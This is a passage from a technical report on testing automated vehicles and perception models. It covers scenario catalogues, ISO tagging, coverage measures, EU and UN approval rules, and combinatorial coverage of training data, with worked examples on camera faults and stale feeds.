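If engineers vary both speeds in steps of 10 km/h and the gap in steps of 5 metres, this logical scenario yields 6 × 7 × 12 = 504 concrete scenarios, and finer steps would yield many more. Catalogues therefore usually group their entries into scenario categories, such as "cut-in", which correspond roughly to the functional level.

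Whether the car ought to avoid a collision in a concrete scenario depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. Here it is 10 metres divided by 8.3 metres per second, or 1.2 seconds. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the car to avoid the collision if

time to collision > v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the time it needs to begin emergency braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). For a difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds. The cut-in in the table is above the limit, so the car must avoid a crash, provided that the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

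None of the three parameters in the logical scenario describes the camera. If the newest image is half a second older than the designers assumed, the car starts braking half a second later, and the time it needs rises from 0.94 to 1.44 seconds. In the concrete scenario, a car with fresh images would match the other car's speed with about two metres to spare, but with the delayed images it would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 18 km/h. Engineers could find this in a simulator by adding just one more parameter, the age of the newest image. Testing six values from 0 to 500 milliseconds would increase the number of tests from 504 to 3,024.

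### Catalogues mined from driving data

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes StreetWise, a scenario catalogue that the Dutch research organisation TNO extracts from recordings of real traffic. The extraction software starts with a list of the objects around the recording car, with each object's type, position and speed. It detects simple activities, such as "changing lane" or "decelerating", and then looks for combinations that form a scenario. For example, a cut-in is a lane change that puts another vehicle directly ahead of the recording car. The software stores each scenario with its parameters, such as speed and gap, and with descriptive tags. It can add the weather, using either the car's rain sensor and wipers or meteorological records for that time and place.

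Because TNO mines whole drives from start to finish, it can calculate how often each category occurs per hour and how its parameters vary. It uses these figures to give a numerical meaning to "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase in the United Nations rules on automated lane keeping. The team chooses a threshold ε, the hourly rate below which it no longer treats scenarios as foreseeable, and finds the parameter range that satisfies

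(occurrences per hour) × (share of occurrences outside the range) = ε

If cut-ins happen twice an hour and ε is once per 1,000 hours, the range may leave out one cut-in in 2,000. This makes the phrase less dependent on opinion, but it ties foreseeability to a measured rate, and an engineer can foresee a frozen camera feed without knowing how often it happens. For very rare scenarios, TNO lets experts estimate the rate instead.

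StreetWise could not easily measure the rate of frozen feeds, because its software works on the list of objects and does not process the images. TNO has good reasons for using these lists. Sensor makers keep their methods for turning raw data into objects secret, and the lists take up about a hundredth of the space and make scenarios from different cars comparable. Companies can also share scenarios without revealing anything about their equipment. But the catalogue describes the traffic that the sensors detected and leaves out the state of the sensors. If dirt hides a cyclist from the camera and no other sensor detects him, the list contains no cyclist and the software treats the drive as uneventful.

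TNO also checks each recording for gaps and discrepancies before mining it for scenarios. A dropped or frozen stretch of data would probably be treated at that stage as a recording problem, not filed as a scenario. This fits StreetWise's main purpose, which is to test how a car decides and moves. A team that uses the catalogue to test perception has to add sensor faults itself.

The designers of StreetWise can think of scenario categories faster than they can add them. TNO grades each category's maturity on a five-level scale. At level 1, someone has thought of the category or seen an example in traffic. Level 2 requires a description and at least one video, and level 3 requires working rules for detecting the category automatically. Levels 4 and 5 add parameters and increasingly reliable statistics. StreetWise can detect dozens of categories, while many others have a description but no detection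 rules yet. More driving also keeps turning up new scenarios, and de Gelder and colleagues note that it is not unusual to meet one for the first time after millions of kilometres.

### Catalogues built from expert knowledge

The Safety Pool database relies more on analysis. The University of Warwick's engineering department WMG and the company Deepen AI opened it to outside users in September 2022. According to *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023), it held more than 250,000 scenarios in early 2023, and over 500 organisations had enrolled. Members earn credits by contributing scenarios and exchange them for scenarios from a restricted section. They cannot pay with money, so even a large carmaker has to share its own scenarios to access that section.

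Siddartha Khastgir of WMG, who also wrote PAS 1883, the British taxonomy of operating conditions, described two ways of generating entries in an interview with James. One uses accident records, insurance claims and driving data to find patterns that lead to crashes or near misses. The other examines the automated system to work out how its design could lead to failure, much as the hazard analyses described earlier do. Most entries are logical scenarios, and an algorithm then picks parameter values likely to expose failures.

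This second approach could produce a scenario with a stalled image buffer, which no mined catalogue would contain. Whether it does depends on the analysts and what they count as part of a scenario. In Khastgir's simple definition, a test scenario describes the behaviour of actors such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The examples in James's article are cut-ins, overtaking, road types and weather. Under Khastgir's definition, a fault in the car's own camera is something to combine with a scenario, and searching the database for cut-ins would not find it.

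Expert-made entries, unlike mined ones, also lack proof that the situation can occur. A mined cut-in happened on a real road at a known rate, but an expert may invent one that is physically impossible, or so unlikely that a maker wastes effort designing for it. TNO therefore recommends combining the two sources. The EU-funded SUNRISE project is building an interface for searching several databases at once.

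### Disturbances and tags in the ISO standards

ISO 34502, one of two international standards that help teams organise scenarios, sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation and considers three kinds of disturbance. A traffic disturbance comes from other road users, such as a car that cuts in. A perception disturbance makes the automated car see the situation wrongly, for example because low sun hides that car. A vehicle control disturbance affects the automated car's own motion, for example when it brakes on a slippery surface. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues relate these categories to the functions of perception, planning and control.

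This division is useful because it lists sensor problems alongside traffic. A team using it has to ask what could go wrong with perception during a cut-in, and a dirty lens is an obvious answer. A late frame is also a perception problem, since the car acts on an outdated picture of the road. But engineers who think of perception as optics and algorithms may not look for faults in how data is delivered.

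ISO 34504 (2024) supplies tags for describing scenarios. The tags form trees that run from general to specific. The tree for movement along the road, for example, branches into standing still, driving forward and reversing, and "driving forward" branches into decelerating, keeping speed and accelerating. In StreetWise, which uses similar trees, a scenario belongs to a category if it has all of that category's tags. A user can therefore search for every vehicle that drives forward or only for those that decelerate.

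Tags also determine what a coverage figure can measure. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) advise teams to derive their tags from the operational design domain (ODD), and suggest the ISO 34504 tags that correspond to an ODD written under ISO 34503. This gives teams a consistent vocabulary, but the tags inherit any gaps in the ODD, such as a missing attribute for lens dirt.

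### Four measures of coverage

A useful measure of coverage should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven is an unsuitable measure because it has no maximum. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp propose four measures that meet both requirements.

Tag-based coverage compares the catalogue with a list of tags. For each pair of a tag L and a category C, the team counts the scenarios in C that carry L and calls this number N(L, C). It also chooses how many scenarios it wants for each pair, n. Coverage is then

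coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The minimum prevents a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. This small catalogue has two categories and two tags:

| Category | Dry road | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 25 | 4 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 10 | 0 |

If the team wants ten scenarios for each pair, the counts are capped at ten and become 10, 4, 10 and 0. Coverage is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The average of the uncapped counts is 9.75 scenarios per pair, close to the target of ten even though nobody has recorded a vehicle braking in the rain.

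The other three measures compare the catalogue with the recordings it came from:

- Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario. Teams can also require two or more overlapping scenarios at each moment.
- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users, such as everyone who comes within 50 metres, who play a part in at least one scenario.
- Actor-over-time coverage also considers how long they do so. If a van stays within 50 metres for 20 seconds but belongs to a scenario only during the five seconds of its cut-in, it counts as fully covered by the previous measure and 25% covered by this one.

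These three measures can reveal traffic that the categories overlook, but not conditions missing from the recordings, because they check the categories against those same recordings. For example, a fleet whose technicians wipe every lens could score 100% on all three measures without recording a single example of a dirty lens.

### Full coverage without weather or sensor faults

The researchers tested their measures on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, which gave 109,986 recordings, and assumed it could see every vehicle within 100 metres. Their software found 237,497 scenarios in ten categories. The most common, with 102,308 cases, was following a vehicle that keeps a steady speed. The rarest, with 819, was merging between two vehicles in another lane.

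That is almost as many scenarios as Safety Pool had in early 2023, but they cover only ten kinds of motorway traffic, so a catalogue's size is a poor measure of its variety.

The experiment used 18 tags, which makes 180 pairs of tag and category. The scarcest pair had 12 scenarios, so tag-based coverage was 100% with a requirement of ten scenarios per pair (n = 10). With a requirement of 100, nine pairs would have fallen short, and coverage calculated from the published counts would have been 96.6%.

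All 18 tags describe other vehicles. Two give the type (car or truck), eight the position, two the relative speed and six the movement. None of the tags or the ten categories covers rain, darkness, a dirty lens or late data. The catalogue reached full coverage without a single scenario labelled with any of these conditions. It could not have included sensor faults, because the drones recorded the traffic from above and the researchers gave every simulated observer perfect sight within its range.

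Adding a tag for a dirty sensor, with no matching scenarios, would lower coverage from 100% to 18/19, or about 95%. The drop would be much harder to notice in a realistic catalogue with more tags. With 200 tags, one condition missing from every category would lower coverage by half a percentage point. A team should therefore publish the pairs that have no scenarios along with the average.

Calculating separate scores for separate groups of tags would also help, as de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp suggest for weather and road type. In a group of four sensor conditions, one missing condition would lower the score by 25 percentage points. Their HighD example has no sensor tags, which shows that a score of 100% can mean very little unless the reader also sees the list of tags. The omission is not a flaw in their mathematics, since they present HighD as an illustration and expect real applications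 to need many more tags and categories.

Even for traffic, the result is weaker than it looks. A tag applies if any nearby vehicle fits it, so a cut-in tagged "truck" may be a car cutting in while a truck drives past in another lane. Full coverage therefore doesn't guarantee ten cases of a truck cutting in. The scenarios are also not independent. A single lane change can count as a cut-in for the driver behind and as a lane change for the driver who makes it. Ten scenarios with a smeared lens could all come from one drive.

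Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the recorded moments, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted the categories. The researchers point out that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. So would two vague categories such as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere". Software that detects scenarios where there are none would also raise it.

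Actor-based coverage was complete only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead. At 15 metres, some vehicles were missed, because in dense traffic the second vehicle ahead can be that close and no category includes a role for it. Coverage dropped much further when the researchers included other lanes or vehicles behind the car. The measure is useful here because a team can use it to decide which categories to add next.

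de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp distinguish coverage from completeness, by which they mean that the data contain every relevant detail. A database with no field for the state of the sensor is incomplete for anyone who wants to test dirty lenses, however many cut-ins it covers. They leave the task of measuring completeness to future research.

Other researchers measure how much of each parameter's range the tests have covered. According to de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, one such method measures coverage of each parameter separately. A team could then score 100% by testing every frame age at low closing speeds and every closing speed with fresh frames, without testing an old frame at a high closing speed.

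### What European approval rules require

Catalogues now matter legally because governments approve automated vehicles partly on the basis of scenarios. The EU regulation that contains the cut-in formula lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic, cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. Manufacturers must use the ones relevant to their ODD and generate others to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures. The regulation divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and accepts both driving data and expert knowledge as sources.

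Under one provision, the parameters of critical scenarios should cover foreseeable values but "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". A manufacturer therefore can't justify leaving out a very short gap, for instance, just by showing that its fleet never encountered one.

The regulation is less precise about coverage. It requires the chosen tests to provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences", but doesn't define "sufficient". Authorities may assess a maker's results by setting minimum thresholds for various measures, but the regulation specifies neither the measures nor the thresholds. As the HighD result suggests, two makers could both report 100% coverage, one with 18 tags and the other with several hundred.

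The regulation covers sensors better than the catalogues do. Makers must show that perception is robust enough to handle malfunctioning sensor data and bad weather. They must explain how the vehicle stays safe when dust, water or ice affects it, and they need a process for managing wear, especially of sensors. The approval authority also feeds in signals that imitate a fault in any individual unit and checks how the system reacts. A frozen camera feed would fit within this test, but the regulation doesn't list particular malfunctions, so somebody still has to propose that one.

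In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added more specific tests, with 17 basic scenarios for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Until then, makers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The amendment prepares the way for unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking.

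Several of the 17 tests concern sensors or data. In one, the tester covers the sensors that watch the car's path. In others, the tester cuts a sensor's data connection or interrupts the wireless link between the car and the car park. None specifies late or frozen data. Two broader tests require a fault in the car park's equipment or in the vehicle, and a tester could choose a frozen feed for either, but the text doesn't suggest it. A disconnected sensor is an easier case than a frozen one because software can notice that no data is arriving.

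### The United Nations regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so the regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

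Both texts put most of the burden of proof on the maker. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The parallel text requires evidence that includes simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

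Regulations address coverage through the safety case. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes R185 as the first regulation to make manufacturers prove that they have covered their operational design domain (ODD), using a documented method with measures and targets. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the regulation. The EU's regulation has required sufficient test coverage since 2022 but does not oblige manufacturers to set numerical targets.

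If makers choose their own measures and targets, they could meet every target with a list that contains only traffic scenarios, unless an assessor can challenge the list. One proposal made during the drafting, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let an authority name scenarios missing from a maker's evidence and request tests of them. The authority could also ask for variations in starting conditions, parameter ranges and assumptions about the environment, including some at or beyond the edge of the ODD. For example, it could ask what happens in a cut-in when the camera data arrives half a second late.

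### Generating scenarios that nobody has recorded

The simplest way to produce new scenarios that go beyond the recorded values is to fit a probability distribution to the recorded parameters and draw new values from it. This works well for ordinary cut-ins, but rare ones lie at the edge of the distribution, where there is the least data. One solution, offered in TNO's report, is to use extreme value theory and fit a separate curve to the values above a high threshold.

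Parameter values can also be combined unrealistically. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues note that researchers often treat parameters as independent, because methods that model them jointly work poorly with large numbers of parameters. An independent model can combine a speed from free-flowing traffic with a gap from a traffic jam. The result might be a cut-in at 130 km/h with a three-metre gap, which looks like a valuable rare scenario but may owe more to the independence assumption than to real traffic.

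Engineers can also recombine parts of real scenarios to create new ones. The StreetWise report describes a study that did this using data from Waymo's self-driving cars and a core set of known scenarios. The researchers considered the new scenarios realistic even though they may never have occurred in the data. This is a judgement, though a reasonable one if each part comes from a real drive.

Learned simulators replace hand-written rules with a model trained on recorded driving. Some predict how other road users will move, and others generate the camera images or lidar points that the car would receive. In principle, such a simulator can take an ordinary recorded cut-in and add snow, darkness or mud on the lens.

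A learned simulator's realism is easiest to check for ordinary traffic, where a team needs it least, because the team can hold back some recordings and compare their speeds, gaps and braking with those in the generated scenes. For a cut-in seen through a muddy lens, the team may have almost nothing to compare with, and the simulator has learned from the same recordings that lacked the condition. Its mud may look convincing to a person but affect a detector differently from real mud. As with injected faults, checking this means comparing the detector's results on the generated scenes with its results on real recordings made through a dirty lens.

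Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of realism to replace such checks. The 2025 review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues covers six main types of scenario measure, and realism is not one of them. According to the review, a file can meet the OpenSCENARIO standard, a common format for simulated scenarios, and still describe two vehicles driving through each other. EU rules require makers to show that their simulations agree with physical tests, and don't accept simulation in place of the prescribed ones.

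Timing faults avoid most of this difficulty. Engineers can produce a cut-in with a stale feed by delaying the frames of any realistic cut-in. They don't need to alter the images, so they only have to justify the delay's length and pattern.

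## Which combinations of conditions are missing from the training data?

A dataset can include many drives in fog and quite a few with a dirty lens, but none with both. Engineers who check one condition at a time will miss this gap. To find it, they have to count combinations of conditions, using methods that come from ordinary software testing.

### Why testers begin with pairs

In combinatorial testing, engineers describe a program's inputs and settings as factors, each with a few possible values. Testing every full combination usually takes far too long, so they pick a small number t and design tests that together include every choice of values for every set of t factors. Testers call such a choice a t-way combination, or a pair when t is 2.

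The shortcut works if only a few factors have to coincide to cause a failure, which is mostly true of ordinary software. Researchers at NIST, the US government's measurement institute, went through 15 years of medical device recalls and counted the factors behind each software fault. For example, a fault that appears only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 involves two factors. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, reports that a single factor caused 65% of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. In counts for browsers, servers, databases and network software, no failure has needed more than six factors.

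Pairwise tests find a smaller share of the faults in some of that other software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites fault reports from several projects in which pairwise tests could find just over 70% of the faults and three-way tests about 90%. Kuhn suggests that heavy use explains part of the difference, because users and testers soon run into the simple faults and the ones that remain need more factors to coincide.

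Tests that engineers write by hand often leave out many combinations. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, mention an analysis of manual tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation. On average the tests contained 78.6% of the possible pairs, 57% of the three-way combinations and 13% of the six-way ones.

It is less clear whether learned models fail in the same way, and in 2023 Kuhn still listed this as an open question for autonomous systems. A fault in a program usually sits in one branch of the code, and the right values trigger it every time. A learned model has no such branch and can misread one foggy image but read the next one correctly.

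### Four factors and 73 pairs

Suppose a team chooses four factors for a car's perception model:

- Weather: clear, rain, fog or snow
- Light: day, dusk or night
- Camera: clean, dirty, condensation or dead pixels
- Feed: fresh, late or frozen

These make 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 full combinations. To count the pairs, the team multiplies the numbers of values for every two factors and adds up the results, which gives 73.

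The team has recorded every kind of weather in every kind of light. But technicians wiped the lenses and a script deleted late or repeated frames, as described in the first section, so the training data has no combinations that include a dirty lens or a stale feed.

| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs in the training data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Weather and camera | 16 | 4 | 25% |
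| Weather and feed | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Light and camera | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Light and feed | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Camera and feed | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 37% |

The bottom row is the dataset's two-way coverage. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define t-way coverage as

coverage_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

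Here D_t is the set of distinct t-way combinations in dataset D, U_t is the set of all valid t-way combinations, and vertical bars mean the size of a set. With t = 4, the same recordings cover 12 of the 144 full combinations, or 8%.

The total doesn't show how uneven the coverage is, so Kuhn and colleagues also report the worst-covered group of factors, which here is camera and feed. The training data contains only one of the 12 camera-feed pairs, the harmless one.

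All these figures depend on the list of factors. If the team had listed only weather and light, the same recordings would contain all 12 pairs and score 100%. The motorway catalogue in the previous section reached full coverage in the same way, with no tags for weather or sensors.

Filling the 46 gaps takes far fewer than 46 new kinds of recording, because each recording contains six pairs. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests that includes every pair. One such array for this example has 16 tests, and each cell below gives the light and feed for one test.

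| Weather | Clean | Dirty | Condensation | Dead pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day, fresh | Dusk, late | Night, frozen | Day, fresh |
| Rain | Dusk, frozen | Day, fresh | Day, fresh | Night, late |
| Fog | Night, fresh | Day, frozen | Day, late | Dusk, fresh |
| Snow | Day, late | Night, fresh | Dusk, fresh | Day, frozen |

The training data already includes the two tests with a clean camera and a fresh feed. The other 14 contain all 46 missing pairs.

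Random collection covers combinations of conditions less efficiently than deliberate selection. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues described a pedestrian scenario with ten factors and 321 valid pairs of factor values. Their software covered every pair with 21 tests, while 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 random tests missed about three. Data collected from real driving would miss more, because the experiment drew fog as often as clear air and fog is much rarer on the road.

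### Comparing training data with data from use

Once a car is on the road, the team can compare its training data with what the car actually meets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC). For two datasets A and B it is

SDCC_t(A, B) = |A_t \ B_t| / |A_t|

where A_t \ B_t is the set of t-way combinations that occur in A but not in B. A result of 0 means that B contains everything in A, and 1 means that they have nothing in common.

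The order of the two datasets matters. To find out what the training data lacks, A must be the data from use and B the training data. Suppose the team runs a summer trial in clear weather, rain and fog, in every light. The trial also includes daytime drives with a dirty camera in all three kinds of weather. It contains 27 different pairs.

| Measure | Pairs that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SDCC(trial, training) | Dirty camera with clear weather, rain, fog, day and a fresh feed | 5/27, or 19% |
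| SDCC(training, trial) | Snow with day, dusk, night, a clean camera and a fresh feed | 5/27, or 19% |

The two results are equal, but the first identifies conditions that the model encountered even though they were missing from its training data, while the second only shows that it didn't snow in summer.

Before deployment, the team has no data from use, so it can use its full list of valid pairs as A. The result is then 46/73, or 63%, which is 100% minus the training data's coverage. SDCC also doesn't account for how often a pair occurs, although Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, point to a later version that counts frequencies.

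### Rotated digits

Missing pairs are worth finding only if models do worse on them. Cody and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits, and it recognised 99% of upright digits that were not in its training data. They then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles.

The researchers described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and which region of an autoencoder's internal map it falls in. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The researchers trained one on upright digits, reduced its numbers to two coordinates, and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. Pairing the four factors gives each image six pairs of values, and an image counts as uncovered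 if at least one pair never occurs among the upright images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Share of images uncovered | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 17% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 21% | 7% | 15% |
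| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 32% | 9% | 28% |

At 45 degrees the network recognised 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones. Recognition rates differ in this way at every angle, so images with a missing pair are harder to recognise than average.

But missing pairs explain little of the overall decline. If the network had done as well on the uncovered images as on the covered ones, its accuracy at 45 degrees would have been 49% instead of 44%, still 50 points below its score on upright digits. Most of the lost accuracy came from images whose pairs were all in the training data, so a team would have been badly wrong to assume that the network was reliable on covered images.

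The last two columns show SDCC in each direction. As accuracy fell, the share of training pairs absent from the test images rose steadily, but the share of test pairs absent from the training data fluctuated between 5% and 10%. The second share measures what the training data lacks. It probably failed to track accuracy partly because SDCC counts each pair once, however many images contain it. The share of images with a missing pair rose at every step, from 2% to 32%, so teams should probably count affected recordings as well as missing pairs.

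The result also depended heavily on the autoencoder factor. In early experiments without it, coverage didn't correlate with error, because rotating a digit doesn't change its loops or its amount of ink. Coverage could reflect rotation only through a factor that changed with it, just as the car team can't find dirty lenses without a factor for the camera. Nobody had specified rotation for the autoencoder, so a learned factor can sometimes substitute for a condition that the team forgot to list. However, an engineer can't work out from a label like "region 14" what to go out and record.

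The method is also limited in service because one of the four factors is the correct digit, so someone has to label an image before checking whether it is covered.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, repeated the exercise on six small public datasets. They compared the test cases that a classifier got right with those it got wrong. Again, training pairs absent from the test cases tracked error better than test pairs absent from the training data. The results varied mainly with the dataset. They tried to reduce this variation by first transforming the data to move the classes further apart. This helped in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in five and hurt in three, all three on the rice data.

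Sample size could explain some of the pattern. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the set of inputs it gets wrong is one ninth the size of the set it gets right. The smaller set will contain fewer of the training pairs even if the errors are random.

### Aircraft in satellite images

NIST's main example concerns moving a model from one place to another, where it must decide whether a satellite image contains an aircraft. One dataset has 21,151 images from Southern California and the other has 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern images did just as well on the southern ones, despite having about half as much training data.

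The researchers described each image by 12 features and cut each feature's range into three equal parts, which gives 594 possible pairs of values from two different features. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% were absent from the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were absent from the northern ones. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and colleagues argue that SDCC could have predicted the surprising result.

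This time, as expected, the model did worse where more of the new site's pairs were missing from its training data. But the example has only two datasets and two transfers, and a measure with no predictive power would get the order right half the time. Kuhn himself says that much more work is needed to understand how these differences relate to accuracy. NIST has continued working on the subject in *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project with Virginia Tech that offers a 2025 short course and exercises with a coverage tool called CoDEX.

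### Driving datasets

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch measured pairwise coverage in two public driving datasets. They used object labels because the datasets didn't have detailed enough labels for conditions such as weather. Cityscapes has labels for 34 kinds of thing, such as "tunnel" or "rider", and each is either present in an image or absent. Any two labels therefore have four possible combinations, which makes 2,244 across all pairs of labels. The training images contain 89.8% of these combinations and the validation images 82.9%. The validation images include no tunnels, so they can't be used to test how a model handles one.

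Cityscapes, as Schmidt and colleagues noted, has no adverse weather either. It still scores nearly 90%, because weather is not among the 34 labels.

The other dataset was A2D2, the Audi recordings in which Zendel and colleagues found spray degrading the camera and lidar together. It has 38 labels and a coverage of 96.4%. One of the three labels with the most gaps is "rain dirt", which comes about as close as any of the labels to describing the camera's condition.

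Research on driving data increasingly looks at combinations of conditions. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which plans datasets for urban driving, compares the operational design domain (ODD) that a team has defined with the one it has recorded, and uses the difference to decide what to collect next. This is the comparison SDCC makes, with the written ODD as A and the recordings as B. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores sets of simulated drives by a weighted average of single-value and pairwise coverage, on the grounds that failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour. With equal weights, the four-factor example would score 65% on single values, 37% on pairs and 51% overall, and the overall figure is harder to interpret than either of its parts.

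*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) holds road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the settings in which a given detector still performs well enough. A team can use such a map to see which of the pairs missing from its training data matter for its detector. Coverage scores don't show this, because they are the same for every detector, even though fog at dusk may make one detector fail and not affect another.

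Other datasets don't record which conditions occurred together. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings from 25 scenarios. These cover four kinds of route, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, plus one of the routes in ordinary light. Each drive counts as only one condition, such as "fog" or "no light", so the categories can't show whether anyone drove through fog in the dark.

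### Labels, bins and impossible pairs

To count pairs, a team needs a value for every factor in every recording. Some values come from outside sources. *Towards Safer Cities* considers taking the weather from Open-Meteo, an online service, but warns that its historical data comes from meteorological models and may not match the weather the vehicle drove through. If a drive through a local shower is labeled dry, the team counts a pair that the dataset may not contain and misses one that it does.

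Other values can be computed from the images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) starts with the weather, scene and time-of-day labels in BDD100K, a large public driving dataset, and adds values for brightness, contrast, clarity and blur. A blur score could flag many dirty or fogged lenses without notes from the technicians, although it can't distinguish condensation from a shaking camera. Feed age has to come from the capture times in the car's logs, so nobody can reconstruct it if the logging software discarded those times.

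Factors such as feed age and rainfall are continuous, so the team must cut them into bins. In the studies above, NIST used equal ranges, Cody and colleagues split ink density into four bins with equal numbers of images, and Cody and Freeman used an algorithm to find five clusters per feature. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning* (2026), Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues placed the cuts where they best separate the classes a model has to predict.

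All four methods use the data to set the boundaries between bins, which works poorly for finding conditions that the data lacks. If every recorded frame is between 30 and 40 milliseconds old, dividing that range into four equal bins will put frames in every bin and give 100% coverage of feed age, even though the data contains no late frames. Boundaries based on engineering limits are safer, such as the 200 milliseconds in the requirements by Abbaspour and colleagues.

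Some pairs of conditions can't occur, so counting them as missing would make full coverage impossible. In the pedestrian scenario, Gladisch and colleagues assumed that a wet or icy road always shows reflections. This rule removed 2 of the 323 pairs and 2,304 of the 11,520 full combinations.

Rules like this can also exclude conditions that are rare but possible. If the car team rules out a dirty lens because technicians wipe it, ten pairs leave the calculation and coverage rises from 37% to 43% with no new data. A team can also exclude real conditions without noticing if it assumes that its recordings contain every relevant pair. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a simulation that has snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine, even though that pair occurs in reality. Each exclusion therefore needs a physical reason beyond the team never having seen the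 condition.

### How many factors to combine

The coverage score depends heavily on t, the number of factors combined. The four-factor training data covers 64% of single values, 37% of pairs, 18% of three-way combinations and 8% of full combinations, so a coverage figure means very little unless t is given.

Higher values of t require more tests. For the pedestrian scenario, Gladisch and colleagues needed 21 tests for pairs, 73 for three-way combinations, 210 for four-way and 1,224 for six-way. But t = 2 can leave three-way combinations untested. The 16-test table above includes rain with a dirty lens, rain at night, and a dirty lens at night, but never all three together. If headlights glare through wet dirt only in that combination, the tests will miss it.

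Whether pairs are enough for learned models depends on what the team wants to know. Tests of single conditions and pairs predict average accuracy under larger combinations fairly closely. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) applied changes such as blur, brightness and zoom to the inputs of image and language classifiers. They ran only the tests with one or two changes and trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four. On five tasks, the second model's overall error was below 7%, and the method saved 60% to 80% of the computation.

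Individual failures are much harder to find this way. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the picture in 20 ways and the wording of the question in 20 ways, for example with blur and typing errors at four strengths, then ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions. For each of two Qwen models, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes. The models still answered between 26% and 29% of these wrongly under at least one combination. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were.

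Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so the failures were thinly spread over many questions. A team that tried a few combinations per question would have seen almost no failures.

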